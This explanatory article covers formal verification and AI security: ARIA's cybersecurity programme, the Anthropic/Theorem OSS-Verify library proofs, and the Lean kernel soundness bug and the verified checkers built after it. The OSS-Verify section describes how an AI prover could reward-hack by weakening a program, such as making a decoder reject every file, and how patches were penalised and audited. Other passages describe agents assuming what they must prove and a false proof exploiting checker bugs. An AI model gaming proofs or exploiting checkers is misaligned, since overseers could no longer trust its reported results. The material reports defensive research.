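In ARIA's design, a database built on top of the language would store models, specifications and proofs, and many AI agents could work on it at once. An ordinary database might have a rule that rejects negative ages, but a rule in this one could be a theorem, and the database would accept a change only with a proof that the theorem still holds. Suppose the database contains a model of a water tank and a proof that it never overflows. An agent proposing a slower valve would have to prove that the tank still won't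 overflow. The checker would recheck only what the change affects, and each agent would work on its own copy and merge the results later.

This would make re-checking faster, but the main effort, as with seL4, has been finding new proofs to replace the ones that a change breaks. ARIA is relying on AI to find these proofs.

If AI writes the proofs, mistakes become more likely to come from the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to judge. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people write these and that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Another group is to study how people with different interests could agree on an acceptable level of risk, and how a regulator could know that a proof applies to the version of the product it is assessing.

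According to ARIA, how much AI can help the programme depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", though its slogan about speed without trust tends to obscure this. ARIA says it is still monitoring whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Their reliability matters even with a proof checker, which won't catch a bad specification that an untrustworthy model helped to write.

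### HACMS as a precedent

The first applications under the new thesis are in cybersecurity. ARIA's main evidence that they can work is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

The HACMS teams built new software for vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They didn't verify every line of it. On the helicopter, seL4 separated the flight controls from less trusted software, such as the program that ran the camera. An attacker who took over the camera would still have to get past seL4 to reach the flight controls.

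DARPA had a red team, a group of experts who attack a system to test it, try this. The team had been able to take over the quadcopter with its original software. In the helicopter test, it began with control of the camera's part of the system and could crash that part, but it couldn't get from there to the flight controls. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, by Ammann in SoTA Letters, describes the result as flight-control software that expert red teams could not break.

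A failed attack is only a test result, and different attackers with more time might have succeeded. It is still useful evidence because a red team attacks the real machine, including the hardware and everything else the proofs assume. HACMS didn't show that ordinary companies could afford to do the same. Ammann writes that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument".

Work on seL4 itself is still slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains its proofs, proved in 2024 that seL4's code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design, was correct. In 2025 it proved that programs can't tamper with one another, and in August 2026 it finished proving confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn another program's information without permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported this last proof. The three proofs took more than two years, even though seL4 already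 had security proofs for another processor.

### The £20 million cybersecurity call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to find out whether AI can make such work fast and cheap enough to matter. Attackers normally have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must protect them all. Finding and fixing bugs with AI doesn't remove this advantage. As Ammann points out in the letter, better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, but defenders also have to install the fixes, often on old systems that can't easily be switched off.

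ARIA argues that proofs could reverse attackers' advantage in "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine. If a proof shows that no input can make a program break its specification, attackers have no such flaw to exploit. ARIA estimates that these attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. The rest involve methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which a proof about the code won't stop.

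The plan was to fund three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build and verify components, and one red team, with £2–3 million, to attack them all. No organisation can be both. The work runs in eight-week sprints:

- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch throughout and prepare its attacks.
- For one week, the red team tries to break the component and writes a report, with evidence that lets others reproduce any successful attack.
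- For the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on the next target with ARIA.

In the 2024 thesis, red-teaming appeared among the methods that people can't rely on to make AI safe, because even skilled attackers can't try everything. Here, red teams look for whatever the proofs leave out, such as a gap in the specification or a false assumption about how people will use the component. Blue teams must also publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for these problems too.

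The timetable is a severe test of how much AI can do. ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people. In six weeks, four people would put in less than half a person-year of work, a tiny fraction of the effort that seL4 took. To make up for this, a large part of the budget is for computing. Teams may spend an average of up to £200,000 per sprint on it, or £1.4 million over seven sprints, which is roughly half of a typical grant.

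One of ARIA's suggested targets is a verified program for managing WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between devices. A company with thousands of laptops and servers needs such a program to decide which devices may connect to which. The program would come with a proof that only authorised devices can find and reach a given machine, even after the company changes its rules or cancels a device's access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company's identity system is accurate, so an attacker who obtained a valid identity could still get in.

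Another is a verified boundary for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. The attacker has no account but can send the server any bytes. The proof would have to show that no such input can crash the program in an exploitable way or get the attacker past the login.

Both specifications are much easier to write than a definition of harm, because they concern only what a program does with its inputs. ARIA also invites work on proof checkers and on the software that runs AI models, where a flaw could let someone steal a model's weights.

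By mid-October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. At the minimum of £2.5 million each, eight blue teams would use up the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for the red team, so either some grants are smaller or the budget has grown. ARIA's programme page gave no names or amounts, only a range of subjects "from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices". The first teams were due to start on 1 September, which would put the first round of attacks in mid-October. In early December, ARIA still said it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and it had published no red-team results.

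### What became of the safety aim

ARIA could be seen as having given up on AI safety and kept the mathematics. Of the three objections that Dalrymple set out to answer, the programme is still working on the first, about specifying safety in the real world, but its first new targets are software rather than power grids. It no longer has a team trying to show that a provably safe controller can compete with an ordinary one. A verified SSH server restrains a hostile AI system that attacks through SSH, but the system could also persuade an employee to give it a password. The programme's new application money goes to securing software, which Hatfield-Dodds had said before the pivot wasn't really an AI safety agenda.

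The other reading is that ARIA found a part of the original aim that it could achieve. The 2024 plan already included defending people against rogue AI, as something that gatekept systems would eventually do. The new plan works on that defense directly and needs far less cooperation. A gatekeeper protects the public only if everyone with a dangerous AI system uses one, while a verified firewall protects the water company that installs it whatever anyone else does. Some of the work does concern AI systems directly, since a project on containing agents is meant to limit what an AI can do even if its goals are bad.

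The second reading fits ARIA's stated reasons better. If models that help people break into computers are already available, hardening the computers lowers an existing risk, and the specifications are feasible to write. But this aim is smaller than the first because it leaves out harms that don't involve software flaws. It also depends on operators installing components that don't exist yet, though ARIA does treat adoption as part of success and judges applicants on it.

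Neither reading is much evidence about whether the gatekeeper would have worked. ARIA dropped it because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely, and never reported that the world models were too inaccurate or the proofs too hard. Critics had predicted those failures, but ARIA cancelled the phases that would have tested their prediction.

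## Anthropic and Theorem verify open-source software

In October 2026, when ARIA's first cybersecurity teams were due to be in their opening sprint, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published results on the same problem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for a common job, such as reading a file format. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked on this with Theorem, and the paper's authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs.

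The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The original seL4 proof took 20 person-years, but it covers much more. It shows that the code meets a full specification, while Claude's proofs mostly show that a program won't crash. Those proofs are still useful because the errors that cause crashes are often the ones attackers use to take over a machine.

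### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test needs a short piece of code, called a harness, that passes the fuzzer's random bytes to the library. For a library that reads image files, it might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  image *img = decode(data, size);
  if (img) free_image(img);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function millions of times with different data. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and changes them further, so it gets deeper into the library than it would with purely random bytes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software, using harnesses that the software's developers maintain, each of which is an entry point into its library.

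The harness above has no expected answer to compare with, so the test passes if the program doesn't crash. That alone would miss many errors, because a program that reads past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for some data) often just reads whatever comes next and keeps running. OSS-Fuzz therefore compiles C and C++ code with sanitizers, which add checks on memory accesses and arithmetic and stop the program if one fails. A sanitizer would catch the error when the absolute-value function negates −2,147,483,648. Some harnesses also have their own checks. For example, one might compress the input, decompress it and stop the program if the result differs from the original.

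Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem's system, OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem. It compiles the library and the harness into a single program and then generates a formal version of this statement:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, every response the modelled operating system may give and every memory layout it may choose, the program finishes normally.*

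The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The 64 MB limit is a setting that anyone can raise by generating a new theorem and proving it again.

Nobody writes any part of this specification by hand, because the developers had already written the harness for another purpose and "doesn't crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser. The project could therefore take on 123 libraries without first working out what each one is supposed to do.

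### The machine and the proof

Claude needs a precise description of what every instruction does to prove anything about a compiled program. Theorem supplied one for RISC-V, an open processor design. The machine's state is its memory contents, the values in its registers (the few numbers the processor is working on) and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction is a rule that turns one state into another. An "add" puts the sum of two registers into a third. A "load" copies a value from memory into a register, but the program crashes if it isn't allowed to access that address.

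Programs also request data and memory from the operating system, so Theorem had to model Linux as well. The proof covers every response the model allows. Linux sometimes returns less than a program requests, such as 600 bytes instead of 1,000. If the model left out these short replies, the proof would miss bugs that only they trigger.

Running the rules one input at a time would be no better than fuzzing. A proof needs facts that hold for all inputs at once. Suppose a loop copies an input of n bytes into a buffer of n bytes, using a counter i that starts at 0. The useful fact is that i is between 0 and n at the start of every pass:

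1. This is true at the beginning, when i = 0.
2. If i = n, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise i is less than n, so position i is inside the buffer and the program can safely write there. The next value of the counter, i + 1, is at most n, so the fact is still true at the start of the next pass.

The argument never uses the value of n, so it works for three bytes and for 60 million. Programmers call such a fact a loop invariant. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that most steps in a proof about a program are routine, but a few discoveries, such as the right loop invariant, often decide whether the proof succeeds.

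Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives this figure for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. It puts the total at about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. At the typical length, 239 proofs would have about 143 million lines, which is much closer to the lower total.

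Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a person as "project manager". In OSS-Verify, the agent receives a theorem and constructs the entire proof.

### Why they chose compiled code

A proof about C source code depends on a model of C and on the compiler preserving the properties proved. C also leaves some results undefined, as in the absolute-value function, while a RISC-V processor produces a definite result. Verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler and replaces the rules of C with the simpler rules of a processor.

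The same tools can also handle programs from other compilers and languages, including code written directly in machine instructions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives these reasons for a similar project. Developers also don't have to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) instead had AI agents translate CPython, the program that runs most Python code, from C into Lean one function at a time. The agents tested each translation on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total, had passed a review by a second agent. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. However, the proofs are about the Lean translation, and only tests connect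 it to the C code, a gap that a proof about the compiled program doesn't have.

Proofs about compiled code are much longer, though, because compilation discards much of the structure that a programmer would use to explain why the code works. Writing them would be miserable for a person, but their length matters less when an AI writes the proof and a computer checks it.

The other drawback is that each proof applies to one particular compiled program. Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", not on RISC-V. They also normally use glibc, the usual standard library on Linux, while Theorem's programs use a simpler one called musl. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl, but 316 in the glibc version that Leip's team had to verify.

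Leip's team, from the security firms Zellic and V12, started in mid-September 2026. It has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in the team's test system.

For somebody who runs one of the 123 libraries on a laptop, the RISC-V proof is therefore strong evidence but not a guarantee. Most memory errors come from the C code, which is largely the same on both machines. But the laptop's compiler could introduce an error, and the laptop uses a different standard library.

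### When a proof attempt finds a bug

If a program can crash, the theorem is false and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. The proof attempt fails at a particular step. For instance, Claude might need to show that i is less than n before a write, but find that the code also lets i equal n. Claude can often use the failed step to find an input that causes the crash. It then patches the library, OSS-Verify generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude tries to prove it.

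This creates an opportunity for reward hacking. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents appear to solve hard problems by assuming what they were meant to prove or by weakening the theorem. Claude can't easily weaken the theorem in OSS-Verify because software generates it from the compiled program, but Claude can change the program. For example, it could make an image decoder reject every file, which would make it easy to prove that the decoder never crashes.

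Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalising patches and giving extra credit for a proof of which inputs a patch affects. A patch that affects only the inputs that used to crash is probably a real repair, while one that affects every valid image clearly isn't. They also logged and audited every patch. The audit is still necessary because a patch that affects few inputs could remove a rarely used feature.

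The project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to produce. OpenNET mentions logical errors as well as buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the end of a buffer. One overflow was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws.

Two further experiments examined whether code behaves correctly, not just whether it crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior.

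Part of the evidence still comes from random testing, which the researchers used to check that this description matches real Python. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the roughly 850 disagreements as known edge cases.

### One harness, one way of using a library

Using a fuzz harness as the specification has a serious weakness. The harness calls the library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof covers only those calls, but other programs may use the library differently.

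Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library for reading a stream of bytes. Its read function should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it uses the stream's total length instead. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests another 40, only 24 remain. The function compares 40 with 64, allows the second request and reads 16 bytes past the end.

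The harness for this library opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining length equals the total length, so the mistake has no effect. OSS-Verify could prove that this harness doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB, and the library would still fail in any program that reads a stream in pieces, as programs normally do. Somebody who saw "verified" next to the library's name would reasonably assume that the proof had ruled out this bug. The example doesn't show that any of the 123 libraries contains such a bug.

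Lim and colleagues propose a different harness, which uses the input bytes to decide which function to call next and with what values, and skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. Each input then corresponds to a program that follows the rules, and the same no-crash theorem covers every such program. AI agents work out the rules from the library's code and documentation, and Lim and colleagues checked the resulting harnesses by hand.

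Anthropic and Theorem have published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. These harnesses are harder to prove because the sequence of calls can be as long as the input allows, and each call may depend on what earlier ones did. They also bring back some of the specification problem that OSS-Verify had avoided, because someone has to decide what counts as legitimate use. If the rules are too strict, the harness will skip calls that real programs make.

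Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows what a more demanding specification involves. The researchers used AI agents to verify code from the messaging app Signal on AArch64 processors. They proved several security properties, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

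This is much more informative about Signal than a no-crash theorem would be, but it also requires more human judgement. Its scope is still limited. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a harness for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

OSS-Verify's model is also limited to single-threaded programs, so it can't find errors that occur when two threads change the same data at once. It assumes a fixed memory budget, hardware that works as designed, and a program compiled into one self-contained file, although most Linux programs load shared libraries when they start.

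Outsiders can check some of the work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing selected materials, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications Claude couldn't prove and parts of the trusted base that weren't public before. EconoTimes doesn't list the proofs about patched programs. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold them, because an attacker can use a patch to find the flaw. But those proofs don't help anyone still running the unpatched version.

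### What a proof costs now

In 2025, Tegmark reported scores for vericoding, in which AI writes both the program and the proof, ranging from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny. Much of the difference is probably because Dafny passes many routine steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof.

Newer results come from other benchmarks, so they don't belong on the same scale. Yao and colleagues tested their AI prover, CoCo-Prover, on five sets of Lean problems. It tries simple automation first, pays for AI reasoning only where that fails, and reuses intermediate results in several proofs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the underlying model, it did better than Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, using the same model:

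| Benchmark | Problems | Codex | CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 single functions | 91.9% | 100% |
| VERINA | 189 single functions | 87.3% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 single functions | 67.5% | 89.6% |
| NTP4VC | 300 conditions from larger programs | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| Vero | 43 tasks from whole code repositories | 2.3% | 53.5% |

The program and the theorem were fixed in advance here, and the AI had to write only the proof. The closest earlier figure is therefore the 96% that Tegmark gave for proofs about existing programs, not the 27% for vericoding in Lean. A perfect score can also overstate what was achieved, because proving that a program meets a wrong specification still counts as a success. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems.

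On the first four benchmarks, CoCo-Prover cost about $0.60 to $1.30 per solved problem. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, it proved all 189 VERINA problems for about $80 instead of $245. But the cheaper model solved only 14% of the tasks in Vero, where a proof may depend on definitions and results from across a repository. Small proofs are therefore already very cheap, but proofs about larger bodies of code still need a stronger model and often fail.

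Prices per function can't be converted into a price for OSS-Verify, whose typical proof is 600,000 lines long. Lim and colleagues write that the cost of generating proofs, among other things, must come down before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing. They also suggest reusing proofs about code that many libraries share. If 50 programs contain the same routine for copying memory, an AI prover should need to verify it only once.

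### The AI risk this lowers

These proofs address the risk that attackers will use AI to break into software. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and grades the worst crash a model can cause from 1 to 5. At grade 5, the model has complete control over what the program does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached grade 3 only once. Claude Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

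Unlike a round of bug-fixing, a proof remains just as useful when better models are released. If the trusted base is correct, no input under 64 MB will crash the program through that entry point, however capable the attacker is.

But 239 entry points are about 3% of the number Anthropic tests its models on, and an attacker can choose a program that calls the library in another way. A red team like the one ARIA plans to fund could test how much the omissions matter by attacking ordinary x86 versions of the 123 libraries. The method may also help attackers for a while, since anyone with a similar system could use failed proofs to find flaws and keep them secret.

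This is a stronger case of cooperation than the 2015 work on self-trusting programs, if cooperation is judged by whether it produces something neither side would have made alone and lowers a specific risk. Theorem had formal models of the processor and the operating system, and Anthropic had a model that could write proofs of this length. The bugs they found were in software that people already use.

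The project does very little about AI systems with bad goals. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* similarly argues that formal methods can reduce the short-term danger from AI-assisted attacks but don't solve AI safety in general. A rogue AI system could still misuse access that people had given it. The proofs also don't show anything about Claude's own aims, and all 180 million lines depend on Rocq's kernel having no soundness bug that Claude could exploit.

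## Bugs in the Lean proof checker and the verified checkers that followed

In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have a soundness bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's proof did not use `sorry`, which marks a missing step in Lean, and it was accepted by both the kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean proofs.

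Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, a statement that can never be true in Lean. Anything follows from False, so Kumar's proof was no evidence against the Collatz conjecture. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug and released patched versions the same week. Such bugs had been rare. *Lean4Lean* states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history.

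### How the false proof got through

Lean users define new kinds of object by listing the ways to build them. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Definitions like this are called inductive types. Here is a slightly more complicated pair:

```lean
structure Box (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  item : α

inductive Crate where
  | empty : Crate
  | holding : Box 7 Crate → Crate
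```

A `Box` has two parameters, a numeric label and the type of thing it holds. A `Crate` is either empty or holds a box, labelled 7, with another crate inside. The definition of `Crate` is nested because `Crate` appears inside another type, `Box`.

To handle the nesting, the kernel replaces `Box 7 Crate` with an auxiliary type that holds a crate, and then checks the rewritten definition. The auxiliary type omits the label because nothing inside a box depends on it. This is harmless when the label is 7, but the kernel never checked that the label was a number, so someone could put an expression there that broke Lean's rules and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

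Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, does its own check of the label. But Lean also allows metaprogramming, in which users write programs that build definitions and can send them straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting this. De Moura called the idea misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

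Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the equivalent of the label, but it accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. An expression that takes a component out of a structure, such as the item out of a box, has to name the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify the name. The false proof exploited this bug with an expression placed in the one spot that Lean's kernel didn't check.

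Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the false proof only passed an old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

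De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep their checkers up to date, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. That is reasonable, but multiplying the small chances of a false proof passing each checker would be the wrong way to estimate its chance of passing both. A proof that is wrong by accident would hardly ever hit a bug in both checkers, while this one fitted both bugs exactly. Checkers can also share a bug. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same one as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. Carneiro was working on a proof that lean4lean is correct but hadn't yet reached inductive types, and finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

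### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thought the problem was the kernel's design, not just a missing check. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he asks why nested types were in the kernel at all. The kernels of HOL Light and HOL4 contain only a little basic logic. Code outside the kernel constructs recursive data types and functions from that logic and proves that they behave as they should. A bug in that code can make a construction fail, but it can't make the kernel accept something false. Paulson admits that deriving features this way is hard work, "like breaking rocks". But he borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison between theft and honest toil, and considers it theft to put a feature into the kernel because that assumes what somebody could have derived.

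He also argues against proof objects (or proof terms), the complete records of proofs that Lean keeps so that other programs can check them. The HOL systems don't need them because the programming language lets only the kernel create theorems. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compared proof objects to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find when one finally comes that the spare doesn't work either.

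De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These faults came from a deliberate search and were not false theorems that people had been relying on, so Paulson's record of real cases was still empty. But the result is good evidence that a second implementation often lacks the first one's mistakes.

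De Moura's argument for proof terms is that they separate the checker from whatever produced the proof. A separate program can read the finished proof term without running any of the prover's code. This is especially valuable with AI-written proofs, because a Lean file can contain programs that run when somebody compiles it. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox first because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

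Paulson is right about the computing resources needed, though. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Proofs of this size are recent. Anthropic's AI produced the 13 million lines in 11 days, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

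Lean's developers have since moved some way toward Paulson's position on kernel size. Arthur Adjedj is working on a "renovation" of the official kernel and on simpler kernels. Breitner built a tool that can construct any inductive type from five basic ones and prove that the result obeys the right rules, which is much like the honest toil Paulson had in mind.

### A checker that Claude proved consistent

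On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, about a search for more Lean kernel bugs. Breitner also noticed a short spike of bugs in other proof assistants. One response was to encourage people to write more checkers, and a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36. But in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he writes that the real fix was always a verified checker, one proved never to accept a proof of a false statement.

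Carneiro's proof about lean4lean seemed far from finished, so Breitner tried something less ambitious, a checker that would justify each step as it ran. The idea was to interpret everything in Lean as a set. For instance, the number 3 belongs to the set of natural numbers, and a proof of a statement belongs to the set that represents the statement. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, it would also have to prove, in a simple system of set theory, that the result had the same meaning.

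He described this to Claude on 30 July. A few weeks later the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but it was too slow to be practical, and he abandoned the design. Much of the extra work came from checking facts that the set theory didn't supply. For example, if "the function that adds one, applied to 3" has a type, an ordinary Lean checker can infer from the typing rules that the function accepts 3. This doesn't follow from the result merely belonging to a certain set, so Breitner's checker had to verify it separately each time it simplified such an expression.

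His next checker, con-leche, relies on one general proof instead of a new justification for every step. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof in Lean, under "heavy supervision" from Breitner, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The theorem states that con-leche is consistent, which has a specific meaning here:

*For every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts, there is a model in set theory.*

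In such a model, False is the empty set, and a proof of False would have to be a member of it, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that Kumar's proof exploited. It also answers people who suspected that Lean's rules for nested types might themselves be contradictory. Breitner had thought that worry was exaggerated and that the code's complicated bookkeeping was more likely to cause trouble.

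The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. It needs an assumption of this kind because Gödel's theorem prevents Lean from proving its own consistency unaided. The strength such a theory needs is well understood. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when infinitely many inaccessible cardinals are added, an assumption that would worry few mathematicians.

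A more practical worry is that con-leche's guarantee would be worthless if Claude's consistency proof happened to exploit another bug in the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof. But the proof is an ordinary Lean development, so anyone can also run it through nanoda and the other checkers instead of relying only on the official kernel. People also have to read the theorem and confirm that it states what they think it does.

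Although con-leche is verified, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib. It checks all 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

### Why there is also a Rust version

The consistency theorem is about con-leche's source code, but people run a compiled program. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in its runtime (the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses), could make that program behave differently from the source code.

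*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes an earlier fault of this kind, found in the summer. Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string went wrong when the requested position was extremely large. Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits used this bug to get Lean 4.33.1 to display a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug was not in the kernel's logic. The team found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

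To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same fault is very unlikely to affect both. They aren't independent in other respects, and an error in the consistency theorem would affect both.

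Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, goes further because its proof covers the machine code that the processor runs. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" for people who care most about soundness. De Moura would like to verify parts of Lean's compiler, which would narrow the gap between Lean and Candle.

Since October, Lean has included the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, rather than continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer.

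### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Five weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a much more important proof for these checkers to verify, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

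Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but volunteers could check them. By the next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof as correct. The certification covers four points:

1. The statement is the right one. It is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical copies of the exported proof.
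3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported version.

The export is a list of definitions and proof steps, with no program to run. If Alpöge's files had contained malicious code, it might have interfered with Lean during compilation, but it couldn't have tampered with a checker reading the export on another computer. De Moura had defended this separation in August. It also helped that not all the checkers depended on Lean 4.33.1, the version Alpöge had used, which still had the string bug.

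Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks he ran on the first day, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Together with the communities' statement, it gives this picture:

| Checker | Written in | Proved consistent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | No | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | No | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
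| lean4lean | Lean | Not yet | Accepted all files, five of them after a time limit was raised |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | Accepted the export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes, through con-leche | Accepted the export by the next day |

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean initially declined the proof because it uses a type they didn't yet support. Declining was the right response, and a newer version of con-leche did support the type. But this means a verified checker can be unavailable when somebody needs it.

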